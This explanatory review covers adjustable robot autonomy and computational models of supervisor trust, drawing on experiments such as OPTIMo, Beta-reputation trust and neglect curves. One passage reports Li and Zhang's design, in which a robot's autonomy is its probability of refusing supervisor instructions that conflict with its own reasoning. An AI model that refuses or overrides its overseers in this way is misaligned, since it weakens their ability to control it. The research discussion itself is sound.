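# Adjusting robot autonomy to human supervision using trust, engagement and emotion

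## What does it mean to adjust a robot's autonomy to its supervisor?

Adjustable autonomy means that a robot's autonomy level, or how much it decides and does without a person's instruction or approval, can change during a task. The robot, its supervisor or both may make the change. The supervisor is the person responsible for the robot's work, who can watch it, instruct it, interrupt it or take over. Roboticists have worked on adjustable autonomy since the 1970s, for uses including space missions, search and rescue, and military vehicles. The level can change in response to the difficulty of the task, a fault in the robot or the supervisor's state, which includes how much they trust the robot, what they are paying attention to and how they feel.

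*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) gives the example of an orchard where a person and a robot both pick fruit, and the person also has to make sure the robot works properly. Suppose a branch blocks the robot's direct path to an apple. The robot can reach for the apple anyway, stop and ask for help, which takes time away from the supervisor's own picking, leave the apple and come back later, or let the supervisor steer its arm with a joystick. The best choice depends partly on the branch and the arm, but also on whether the supervisor will let the robot try, would notice a question, and is in any condition to take the controls.

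### Levels of autonomy, and the trouble with a single scale

Engineers usually describe autonomy as a scale of levels. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers on robots that change their level of autonomy, traces this approach to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. Their scale had ten levels, each requiring less human intervention than the one below. The scale for cars is similar, running from Level 0 (the human drives) to Level 5 (the car drives under any condition).

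A single scale of autonomy is too coarse to describe an orchard robot that might find apples with its camera unaided, leave the person to judge ripeness, and then pick whatever the person points at. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. They also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A picker who no longer steers the arm, for example, now has to monitor it, which is not always easier.

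Reinmund and colleagues cite several other critics who question the assumption that any increase in a robot's autonomy reduces a person's control by the same amount. Bradshaw and co-authors argue that a more autonomous system does not necessarily need less human control, and Shneiderman proposes a two-dimensional scheme in which both can be high. Endsley makes the point most relevant to supervision, that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseer is to know what is going on and be able to take over when needed. So when a robot tries to hand over control, its earlier independence has already made its supervisor less ready to take it.

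The word "autonomy" is also used in different senses. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition. In 178 of those, autonomy meant freedom from human involvement while the robot runs. The taxonomy calls this operational autonomy and distinguishes it from intentional autonomy, the degree to which the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally, and from cognitive autonomy, which covers reasoning, deciding and weighing goals. A robot that wanders at random has complete operational autonomy and no intentional autonomy, while a drone swarm under close human direction has little operational autonomy and a lot of intentional autonomy.

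The distinction may explain some contradictory results. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust and another in which it lowered trust. They suggest that the first study varied how much people intervened, while the second concerned the robot's cognitive abilities. This is a plausible reading of the two papers, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying both factors in one experiment.

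It certainly matters for assistance-seeking, the robot's choice to stop and ask for help instead of acting alone. On the ladder, a robot that asks has moved down. Yet if it asks because it has worked out that its chances are poor, it has exercised judgement to get there, and Kim and colleagues count a robot's selection of its own autonomy level as a sign of intentional autonomy. (A stronger sense, which *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* treats as critical, takes in decisions that go beyond serving a human command, including decisions to override one.)

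*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) treats autonomy as a privilege that people grant a machine, not a property of the machine itself. People grant it either because testing and experience have shown that the machine can handle the task or because distance or danger makes it impossible to control. On this view, two supervisors could reasonably give the same robot arm, running the same software, different amounts of autonomy.

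### Who makes the change, and on what grounds

Reinmund and colleagues sort the systems in their review by who may change the robot's level of autonomy. Under human initiative, only the operator can change it. The robot may request a change, as in one design that predicts how likely the robot is to reach its goal, but the operator can refuse. Under system initiative, software makes the change. One such system learned to assign each task to the person or the robot, depending on which it predicted would finish more efficiently. Under mixed initiative, either the operator or the software can make the change. In one experiment in the review, mixed initiative improved both performance and workload compared with human initiative, though only for navigation in a simulated environment. Some authors use "adjustable" for systems that the person changes and "adaptive" for systems that change themselves,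 but many others use the two words interchangeably.

Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, consider who may stop the automation as well as who may start it. Under management by exception, the robot continues until the person notices a problem and stops it. Under management by consent, the robot must make its limits known and indicate clearly when it will stop by itself. Management by exception works if the supervisor can easily see the automation's limits. Goodrich and colleagues recommend management by consent where those limits are hard to see or where the operator is neglecting the robot, as a supervisor busy working in an apple tree surely is.

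The review distinguishes changes in autonomy triggered by the task, the robot's internal state, the environment and the operator. Among the operator-triggered systems, one used eye trackers and sensor wristbands to measure mental processing and stress, and another gave the robot more autonomy when it classified its operator as a novice.

The evidence from these 42 papers is limited, and hardly any of the 28 experiments resembled ordinary work in an orchard. Half took place in virtual environments and the rest in physical settings such as indoor obstacle courses. Eleven recruited students from the researchers' own universities, and five used members of the research team.

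### What happens to a neglected robot

Goodrich and colleagues make the simplest argument for giving a robot more autonomy when its supervisor is busy. Their "neglect curve" plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. A remotely steered robot starts out highly effective, but its effectiveness soon drops sharply. A fully autonomous robot stays at a constant, lower level because it can do fewer things but keeps doing them without attention. A robot following waypoints (a list of places to drive to) falls in between, and does well until the list runs out. A more autonomous robot is therefore the better choice when the supervisor will look away for a long time.

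In 2001 these curves were sketches, and the experiments in the paper's title were still plans. In one, an operator would steer a robot around the top floor of a building while repeatedly subtracting seven from 3653. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reported the measurements in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software locked them out of it for a set time and gave them a second robot or some arithmetic. Performance was how much closer the robot got to its goal in each moment, divided by the most it could have covered at top speed.

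Students controlled robots with a joystick, single instructions such as "turn left at the next intersection", or a list of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, the robots with waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while those under the other two schemes were at or near zero.

The same paper derives two numbers from the curves. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its peak. Dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one gives the largest number of identical, independent robots that one person can run. For example, if each robot can be ignored for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can run up to four. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures autonomy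 itself by neglect time.

A smaller test with a real robot gave a more mixed result. Eight students drove the robot through a condemned building and played Tetris whenever they had to leave it alone. This time, peak performance was higher with single instructions than with waypoints, largely because the robot did not know precisely where it was and so misplaced some of its waypoints. With waypoints, which gave the robot more independence, performance still declined more slowly when the robot was neglected.

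The measure also records progress towards a goal, so a neglected robot can lose points by stalling or going the wrong way. However, it doesn't separately penalize accidents that a watching supervisor would have prevented. This hardly matters for a robot in a maze, but a long neglect time measured this way would be a poor reason to leave a robot unsupervised while it swings an arm near people.

### The price of waiting for an answer

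The robot in the orchard may ask its supervisor for a decision and get no reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the same problem with software assistants. The Electric Elves system gave each member of a research group an agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its owner for presentations. The first version learned from examples when to leave a decision to its owner, but it then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday then reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

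Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single rigid handover was the mistake, whichever way it went. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. The strategy they write as H(5)A means: ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide. For a time limit $T$, its expected value is

$$EU_{HA}=\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt\;\times\;[Q_A(T)-W(T)]$$

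$P(t)$ describes how likely the person is to answer at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions (including the harm from mistakes), and $W$ is the loss from waiting. The first term covers an answer that comes in time. The second term is the probability that no answer comes in time, multiplied by the value of the agent's own decision minus the loss from waiting. Acting at once is worth $Q_A(0)-W(0)$, so the agent should ask first only if the formula gives a higher value.

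A supervisor's inattention can justify either more autonomy or less, depending on $Q_A$. Inattention affects $P(t)$ because a busy supervisor is less likely to answer, and this shifts weight from the first term to the second. If the robot is good at the job, asking wastes time and it should go ahead. If it is bad at the job, the supervisor's silence doesn't make it any better, and going ahead can cause mistakes like the cancelled research meeting.

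Scerri and colleagues also let the agent gain time for a decision by changing the arrangements around it, though doing so had a downside. Friday could delay a meeting by 15 minutes. The orchard robot could pick somewhere else and return to the difficult apple later. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* similarly suggests that when a machine can no longer do a task safely, it may be better for it to alert the person and switch to something it can do than to hand the task back, as is common. Handing the task back assumes that the person is following it closely enough to take over, although the autonomy was meant to free them for other work.

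The revised Elves ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of such decisions, which their designers judged sensible. Users still wanted guarantees, so the designers let them forbid particular actions regardless of the calculation's result.

### What trust, engagement and emotion could add

Mangalindan and Srivastava adopt a definition of trust as a person's attitude that the robot will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure could hurt them. Trustworthiness is how well the robot actually performs and behaves. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness on the task at hand. Trusting the robot more than that is overtrust, which invites misuse, where people rely on the robot for work it does badly. Trusting it less is undertrust, which leads to disuse, where people don't use a capable robot.

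*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* quotes Mayer's rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control them. The article then notes a study in which people reported more trust in a robot that they controlled, and raises the question of what the study measured. The same question applies to most research on supervised robots, because a supervisor who can stop the robot is not very vulnerable to it.

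Reliance is easier to identify than trust because it is behaviour. The supervisor lets the robot act instead of intervening. Trust is a hidden state that a robot can only infer from behaviour, reports or sensors, and researchers do not agree on how to interpret the behaviour. Reinmund and colleagues found that papers measured how often the autonomy level changed and how long each level lasted, but variously treated these measurements as signs of reliance, trust, or the efficiency or effectiveness of the interaction.

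Engagement is a person's active involvement in an activity, which may not be supervising the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava's participants supervised a simulated robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball, and "engagement" in their model refers to the ball task. In the model, a supervisor is more likely to interrupt the robot on hard jobs when trust is low or when engagement with the ball is low. A supervisor absorbed in other work is therefore less likely to interrupt, which looks the same to the robot as trust.

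Affect covers emotion, mood and stress. A supervisor may be tense because they have seen something go wrong, are overloaded or have had a bad morning, and a wristband sensor does not distinguish between these causes. At best, trust helps the robot predict whether the supervisor will intervene, engagement indicates whether they are available, and affect suggests whether something may be wrong, but none of these measures whether the arm can get past the branch.

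The scoring in Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment shows how the two halves of the decision fit together. Their robot collected items from shelves, succeeding 96% of the time when the path was clear and 75% when an obstacle blocked it. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, earned 1 if it asked for help, and got nothing if the supervisor interrupted. With a supervisor who never interrupts, trying a blocked item is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly better than asking. If the supervisor lets the robot proceed with probability $r$, the value drops to $1.25r$, and trying beats asking only when $r$ is above 0.8. For a clear path the corresponding figure is about 0.37. (This counts one item at a time and ignores any effect on later trust or on the supervisor's other task.)

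So on blocked items the robot should ask a sceptical supervisor but go ahead under a trusting one, even though it fails a quarter of its attempts under both. This advice also depends on the penalty for failure being small. If the robot lost 8 points for a failure instead of 4, trying a blocked item would be worth only 0.25 points even with a supervisor who never interrupted, and the robot should ask no matter how much the supervisor trusted it.

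## How can a robot estimate how much its supervisor trusts it?

In the shelf-picking experiment, whether the robot should attempt a blocked item depended on how likely its supervisor was to let it proceed. That likelihood depends partly on the supervisor's trust, which the robot has to estimate. It can ask the supervisor, watch for interventions, record gaze or bodily signals, or infer trust from its own successes and failures.

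### What each kind of evidence misses

The most direct method is to give the supervisor a questionnaire. Researchers have mostly done this once, at the end of an experiment. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) points out that a single rating doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. Repeated questionnaires do show this, but they interrupt the supervisor's work.

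In Xu's *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), twenty-one robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone that followed roads and coastlines, in ten sessions of about a minute each. They rated their trust after each session and, during it, pressed a button every five to ten seconds to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The gamepad vibrated to remind them. Several participants admitted pressing hastily or by accident. In an earlier experiment by Xu, one person found the rating scale, from no trust to complete trust, far too wide to register small changes. People also found it hard to rate a robot before they had worked with it.

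Researchers still fit and score their models against such ratings. An "error" of 0.1 is therefore the difference between a model's estimate and the trust people reported, and nobody knows how much those reports differed from their actual trust.

A robot can record interventions without any extra effort from the supervisor. In Xu's data, trust ratings followed the frequency of interventions much more closely than they followed the robot's own count of its failures. But people also took the controls for reasons unrelated to trust, such as steering the drone towards a new target, and some people like to micromanage.

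Reliance can also stay the same while trust changes. Xu's participants flew each route twice, and their trust ratings changed with no significant difference in how often they intervened. The scoring also gave them a reason other than trust to leave the robot alone, because they earned points at a tenth of the usual rate while steering. A robot could mistake that restraint for trust, as it could when a supervisor is busy with other work.

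Gaze and bodily signals require no deliberate action from the supervisor. Guo and Yang describe a system that used electrical brain activity and skin conductance to classify people as trusting or distrusting. Lu and Sarter inferred trust from how long people's eyes rested on one spot and the path their eyes took across the display. Guo and Yang object that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. The signals are also as ambiguous as a wristband's stress readings, since a supervisor may look away from a robot because they trust it or because something else needs their attention.

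Finally, a robot always has some record of its own performance, but this record can be wrong. Xu's robot registered a failure only when its software found no boundary to follow, so it counted following the wrong coastline as good performance. Even when the record is right, a failure affects the supervisor's trust only if the supervisor notices it.

### From a time series to a count of experiences

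Lee and Moray published an early model of changing trust in 1992. It is a time series, meaning that it calculates each value partly from the one before. Using the descriptions that Guo and Yang and Xu give, one can write it in outline as

$$T_t=a\,T_{t-1}+b_1P_t+b_2P_{t-1}+c_1F_t+c_2F_{t-1}$$

where $T$ is trust, $P$ is how well the automation performs, $F$ records its faults, and the researchers fit the other numbers to people's ratings. The first term gives trust its inertia. If $a$ is 0.9, for instance, nine tenths of any loss of trust carries over to the next step, so trust recovers gradually after a fault even if everything then works.

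The equation is linear, which causes two problems. A fault subtracts the same amount of trust whether the supervisor has watched the robot for five minutes or five months. A long run of good or bad results can also push the prediction off the rating scale, so the researcher has to limit it to the scale's range.

Guo and Yang avoid both problems with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers set its shape: $\alpha$, which accumulates good experiences with the robot, and $\beta$, which accumulates bad ones. Expected trust is

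$$\hat t=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. These amounts differ from person to person, and $w^f$ was larger than $w^s$ for most people in Guo and Yang's data.

In an example with invented numbers, a supervisor starts with $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=4$, so expected trust is 0.60. The robot succeeds, which adds 1 to $\alpha$ and raises expected trust to 7/11, or about 0.64. Then it fails, which adds 3 to $\beta$ and lowers expected trust to 7/14, or 0.50, below where it started.

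If the same supervisor had started with 60 and 40, expected trust would also have been 0.60, but the success would have raised it only to 0.604 and the failure lowered it only to 0.587. Trust therefore changes less as experience accumulates, as earlier experiments had found. Whether a success or a failure changes trust more also depends on the starting point. For someone who starts at 1 and 9, with trust of 0.10, a success raises trust by 0.08 and a failure lowers it by only 0.02, because it is already close to zero.

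If the robot succeeds with a constant probability $r$, expected trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s+(1-r)\,w^f}$$

With the weights from the example, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.75, compared with 0.90 if the weights were equal. The lower value doesn't show that the first supervisor undertrusts the robot, because a trust rating of 0.75 is not a forecast that the robot will succeed 75% of the time. Guo and Yang's participants rated the robot's reliability separately from their trust in it. Deciding whether trust is calibrated requires measuring trust and trustworthiness on a common scale, which this formula doesn't provide.

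Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking images for threats. The drones' threat detectors were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. Guo and Yang left out one person at a time and used data from the other 38 to form a starting guess for that person's four parameters: the initial $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the two weights. They then gave the model that person's ratings for the first ten trials and one rating in every ten after that.

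The model's root mean square error, which penalizes large misses, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. The error fell to 0.059 when the model received every second rating and rose to 0.085 when it received one in 25. Lengthening the initial training from five trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. So it seems more useful to keep asking the supervisor for occasional ratings than to ask for many at the start.

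The comparison doesn't include the simple method of assuming that trust stays at the last reported value until the next report. Most people's ratings stabilized after the early trials, so this method might have worked well.

The model also fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model's pattern, "oscillators", whose ratings swung up and down, and four "disbelievers", who reported very low trust almost all the time. The robot's record of successes is almost no help in estimating a disbeliever's trust.

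Between reports, this model uses only the robot's performance, so it estimates the trust a person would have if they had seen every result and reacted as they usually do. It cannot detect when a supervisor has missed the last three failures and is therefore likely to overtrust the robot.

### OPTIMo: adding what the supervisor does

OPTIMo, Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, also uses the supervisor's behaviour. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the software updates over time. It divides the interaction into short windows, typically three seconds long, and keeps a probability for each of 300 possible levels of trust.

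In each window, the model first moves every candidate level according to the robot's performance $p$:

$$\mu_k=t_{k-1}+\omega_b+\omega_p\,p_k+\omega_d\,(p_k-p_{k-1})$$

Here $t_{k-1}$ is the previous level of trust and $\mu_k$ is the centre of the range of likely new levels. The three weights represent the person's general drift, their response to current performance, and their response to a change in performance.

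The second step compares each candidate trust level with what the supervisor just did. If the supervisor took over, trust levels at which this person rarely takes over become less probable. The calculation also includes the person's general tendency to intervene, any recent drop in trust, and external events such as a change of target, because these can also lead to a takeover. Button presses and questionnaire answers, when available, narrow the range further. The result becomes the starting point for the next window.

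The software learns the weights separately for each person. In Xu's example, one participant's trust rose by 0.0064 in each three-second window while the robot performed well, dropped by 0.0118 when it first failed, and kept dropping by 0.0089 per window until the robot recovered. If his trust was steady at 0.80 and there was no external reason to intervene, the model gave a 99.6% probability that he would take over. At 0.90, the probability was practically zero. This man might therefore take over even when his trust was quite high, while the same action from a more relaxed supervisor could mean that trust had collapsed.

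The model can also represent two explanations at once. If the robot keeps failing while an inattentive supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained", the probabilities may peak at both low and high trust. A single number would not show this conflict in the evidence.

Xu trained OPTIMo on each participant's first five sessions and tested it on the same person's last five. Its average error was 0.12 with one estimate per session and 0.16 with one every three seconds. A personalised version of Lee and Moray's model, which used the robot's own failure record, had an error of 0.32. A version that pooled all the participants' data and also used an outside measure of the robot's performance had an error of 0.14. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, although with five test ratings per person even a good model would often fail to reach significance.

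Guo and Yang's comparison reached the opposite ranking, with OPTIMo last, at 0.139. However, they had removed its behavioural inputs so that every model would work from performance alone. That is a fair test of how the models handle performance, but it leaves out the main reason to use OPTIMo, which is that it also uses behaviour such as the supervisor taking over. A robot that can detect takeovers has little reason to ignore them when estimating trust.

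### One model for everybody?

Both of these models assume that a person's trust follows one rule throughout. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used two linear equations and switched between them:

$$T_{k+1}=\begin{cases}A_{\text{bad}}\,T_k+B_{\text{bad}}\,P_k+G_{\text{bad}} & \text{if } P_k<0\\ A_{\text{good}}\,T_k+B_{\text{good}}\,P_k+G_{\text{good}} & \text{if } P_k\ge 0\end{cases}$$

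$P$ is the robots' recent rate of success minus their longer-term average, so it is negative when they are doing worse than the supervisor has come to expect. Near the ends of the scale, the model switches to four other equations that keep trust between 0% and 100%. The model takes in a new value only when it differs enough from the last one, which suits a supervisor who checks in occasionally and a robot that reports only when something has changed.

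Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching a 50 km by 50 km area for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also did subtraction problems for points and reported each rise or fall in their trust, in steps of 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused to ask for one, so even this event-driven model relied on regular questions during training.

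The researchers then grouped participants by how quickly their trust adjusted in bad and good spells. They called 59.2% ambivalent, 32.6% pessimistic and 8.2% optimistic. (These percentages fit 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49 and not 51.)

- **Ambivalent** supervisors' trust adjusted at about the same speed in both kinds of spell. They were not perfectly even-handed, however. In the fitted equations, a shortfall in performance moved their trust nearly three times as much as an equally large improvement.
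- **Pessimistic** supervisors were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. At each step, their trust closed about 1.2% of the gap to its new level in a bad spell and 0.3% in a good one.
- **Optimistic** supervisors were quick to gain trust and slow to lose it. The corresponding figures were 0.4% in a bad spell and 2.9% in a good one.

A single model fitted to all the supervisors most closely matched the ambivalent ones. A robot using that model would tend to overestimate a pessimist's trust after losing some of it, and to underestimate how fast an optimist's trust was growing. An average model can therefore describe the sample well and still give the robot poor estimates for two in five people.

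Williams and colleagues found that each group's model had a lower worst error on the second session than the population model. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models also had a lower worst error than separate models for each person. They attribute this to the individual models fitting the quirks of the first session too closely. These comparisons probably make the group models look better than they are, because the worst error among four people tends to be smaller than the worst among everyone.

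The labels may also make the equations sound more psychological than they are. For the pessimistic group, the fitted coefficient on performance is negative in both kinds of spell, so doing slightly better within a spell slightly lowers predicted trust. Anyone's trust is unlikely to work this way. More likely, performance explained little of what these people reported, and the predictions depended mostly on the other terms. The optimistic group has only four members, too few to estimate how common such supervisors are.

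### Within one task, and from one person to another

A robot arm that waits until the end of a task to update its trust estimate may detect too late that its supervisor has become nervous. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Beta model to update at each of 20 steps within a task. The robot carried a tile past an obstacle. A person first demonstrated the task by guiding the arm by hand, and the software learned from these demonstrations to score each of the robot's movements. A score above a threshold added to $\alpha$ and a score below it added to $\beta$, while older experience gradually counted for less.

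The new model updates its trust estimate during each run. In the first test run, the estimate fell from 16% to below 10% halfway through, then rose to about 21% as the tile reached its target. The participant reported his trust only after each run, so it is unknown whether his trust actually dipped. The new model was closer to his ratings than Guo and Yang's once-per-task model in three of five runs. In the fourth run, its error was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for the older model. The older model was closer in the first two runs.

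The study also had only one participant, a 25-year-old man with technical experience of working with robots. It shows that the calculation can run during a task and give plausible estimates, but not that trust actually changes from step to step as estimated. Dagdanov and colleagues also mention that the Beta model's uncertainty shrinks with every update, so 20 updates per task shrink it very quickly, even though each task adds only one new rating.

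In larger teams, people also form opinions of robots that they have never used. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, a paper on what they call trust inference and propagation, added this second-hand experience to the Beta model. Suppose that a colleague tells a supervisor how much they trust a certain robot. If the colleague's trust is higher than the supervisor's own, the model adds to the supervisor's good experiences:

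$$\alpha_{\text{new}}=\alpha_{\text{old}}+\hat s\times(\text{trust in the colleague})\times(\text{colleague's trust}-\text{own trust})$$

If the colleague's trust is lower, $\beta$ grows by a similar amount. For example, a supervisor with $\alpha=\beta=5$ has a trust of 0.50 in the robot, and a colleague reports 0.90. If the supervisor trusts the colleague at 0.8 and $\hat s$ is 5, then $\alpha$ grows by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the supervisor's trust in the robot rises to about 0.57. If the supervisor trusted the colleague at only 0.2, it would rise to about 0.52.

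In a test of this, fifteen pairs of people did a threat-detection task with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, told their partner how much they trusted it, and then rated the drone that the partner had used. The model's error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one when it included second-hand experience, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 when it didn't. These errors were measured on the same data used to set the model's parameters. Including second-hand experience also adds two parameters per person and drone, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

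Still, colleagues' opinions probably have some effect on a supervisor's trust. That trust may rest on a recommendation from someone who saw the robot do an easier job, or on a warning about a fault that an engineer has since fixed. The robot could not detect either from its own history with the supervisor. In the experiment, the partners exchanged a number after every session and the model received it, but a robot in an orchard would not usually hear what the pickers say about it. The model also assumes that people report their trust truthfully, which seems safer for two volunteers sharing a bonus than for a workforce with mixed feelings about the robot.

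### Will a model work with new people, tasks and robots?

These studies are better tested than much of the field. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers published from 2013 to 2023. About half model only a person's trust in the robot. Most of the others model the robot's trust in the person, which is its estimate of how able and ready the person is to do a task.

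Fifty-five of the 101 papers tested their models only in computer simulation, and 30 used only real-world experiments, most of them in laboratories. Some of the simulations involved no people. In these, the researchers chose values for qualities such as a robot's reliability and transparency, then used equations to calculate the resulting trust. This can reveal a mistake in the equations, but it can't show that anyone's trust behaves that way. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) criticizes simulated teams on similar grounds, and aims to match its own model to the combined results of earlier experiments.

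Vinanzi and colleagues also found no agreement on how to measure success. About a quarter of the papers measured quality by the trust value that the model itself had calculated. Most compared a robot that used the trust model with the same robot without it. This tests whether the whole system works better, but a robot could improve for reasons unrelated to an accurate estimate of trust, such as having become more cautious. Vinanzi and colleagues count only two papers that compared their model with other researchers' models, one of them on OPTIMo. There are at least three, because Guo and Yang's paper, which is also among the 101 reviewed, makes such a comparison too.

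The evidence on whether a robot can estimate a new person's trust is mixed. Guo and Yang's test is the most relevant, because they built the model without data from the person whose trust it predicted, but that person still had to supply ten ratings at the start and more along the way. Xu tried to predict changes in new people's trust from their experiences with the robot and a few ratings of its performance. On a scale from −1 to 1, Xu expected 95% of the errors to fall within 0.37 in either direction, and judged the model only moderately useful. Differences between people had mattered more than what happened during the flights, which is why OPTIMo is trained separately for each person. Williams and colleagues suggest that a robot could assign a new supervisor to one of their three groups instead of fitting a full model, but they tested the groups only on a second session with the same people.

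A supervisor who trusts a robot to carry apples may not trust it to prune the tree, but a single count of successes and failures doesn't distinguish between the two tasks. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) presents models that let trust vary across tasks, including tasks that the researchers describe to the software in words. The other models could keep a separate count for each task, but every new task would start with no evidence.

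None of the error figures above comes from a model that researchers fitted with one robot and then tested with another. Even a change to the same robot could make the estimates less accurate. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant, so after a software update that halves its failures, their model would still give the old failures full weight. The supervisor might do the same, or might have read the release notes and decided to disregard the old failures, so the robot would have to ask.

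## What should a robot do when it is trusted too little or too much?

A robot that estimates its supervisor's trust can use the estimate in three ways. It can match its autonomy to that trust, doing more alone as trust grows. It can act to gain or keep trust. Or it can try to correct trust, raising or lowering it towards the level that the robot's actual abilities justify.

Matching a robot's autonomy to its supervisor's trust is meant to give the robot about as much autonomy as the supervisor will accept. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) describe several such systems in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*. In one, a person and a robot move an arm into position. When estimated trust is low, the robot only reacts to the person's pushes, and when it is high, the robot anticipates the movement and shares the effort of planning it. In another, a person and software jointly steer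 mobile robots, and higher trust gives the software's commands more weight. If trust alone sets the level of autonomy, a bad robot gets full autonomy when its supervisor trusts it too much, and a good robot gets almost none when its supervisor is nervous.

Building trust is meant to make the supervisor confident in the robot, or at least keep them from interfering. This helps when the robot is capable and its supervisor underrates it, but makes matters worse when the robot is incapable. *Trust-aware planning*, a paper on repeated work with the same person, points out that behaving as the person expects can also be inefficient, because the person and the robot may understand the task differently.

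Correcting trust aims to calibrate it to the robot's actual ability, so the robot must know how capable it is. This approach is also less common. Hussein and colleagues found that most adaptive systems respond to a loss of trust but not to overtrust.

### When autonomy follows trust down

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, object to matching a robot's autonomy to its supervisor's trust because of what happens when trust is low. They define the autonomy level as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the robot obeys an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning, so a robot at 0.9 refuses nine in ten such instructions. If the level follows trust, a distrustful supervisor gets an obedient robot, and may then micromanage it or stop using it. This adds to the supervisor's work and wastes any knowledge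 the robot has that the supervisor lacks. The robot also gets few chances to show that its own decisions are right, so the supervisor may never come to trust it.

Their alternative borrows from a theory of evolution in which short upheavals interrupt long stable periods. In stable periods, the robot still matches its autonomy to trust. At the start of the work, or after something has damaged trust, it also tries to repair trust. It might explain a decision, ask for confirmation before going against an order, or report the estimated probability of danger. It infers trust from the supervisor's commands and queries.

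Sixteen students tested this in a simulated earthquake rescue, each directing two robots. One building had a gas leak that could explode, and only the robots could detect it. In the baseline, each robot's autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust the student had reported after practising. With the new strategy, the students prevented the explosion almost every time, significantly more often than in the baseline, and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the new strategy, though two said people should still have a manual override.

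The experiment doesn't really test the objection, because the baseline's autonomy never changed. A robot whose autonomy rose and fell with trust might also have done well once its supervisor had seen it find a gas leak. It is also unclear whether the explanations helped or only the extra autonomy did. Since only the robots could detect the gas, robots that disobeyed more often would probably have prevented more explosions even without giving explanations.

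### Learning from interruptions

A robot could also treat low trust as a sign that it should change how it works. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, built a simulated vehicle that does this. They call the estimate "inverse" because software agents usually calculate how much to trust others, whereas this one estimates how much its operator trusts it. It keeps a running score for its current way of driving:

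$$\text{Trust}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\times \text{int}_i$$

Here $\text{int}_i$ is +1 if the robot completed command $i$ and −1 if the operator interrupted it. The weight $w_i$, from 0 to 1, reflects seriousness, so an interruption counts for more if the robot hurt someone than if it was slow. At +5 the robot settles on its current behaviour. At −5 it rejects that behaviour and tries a small variation on whichever rejected behaviour lasted longest.

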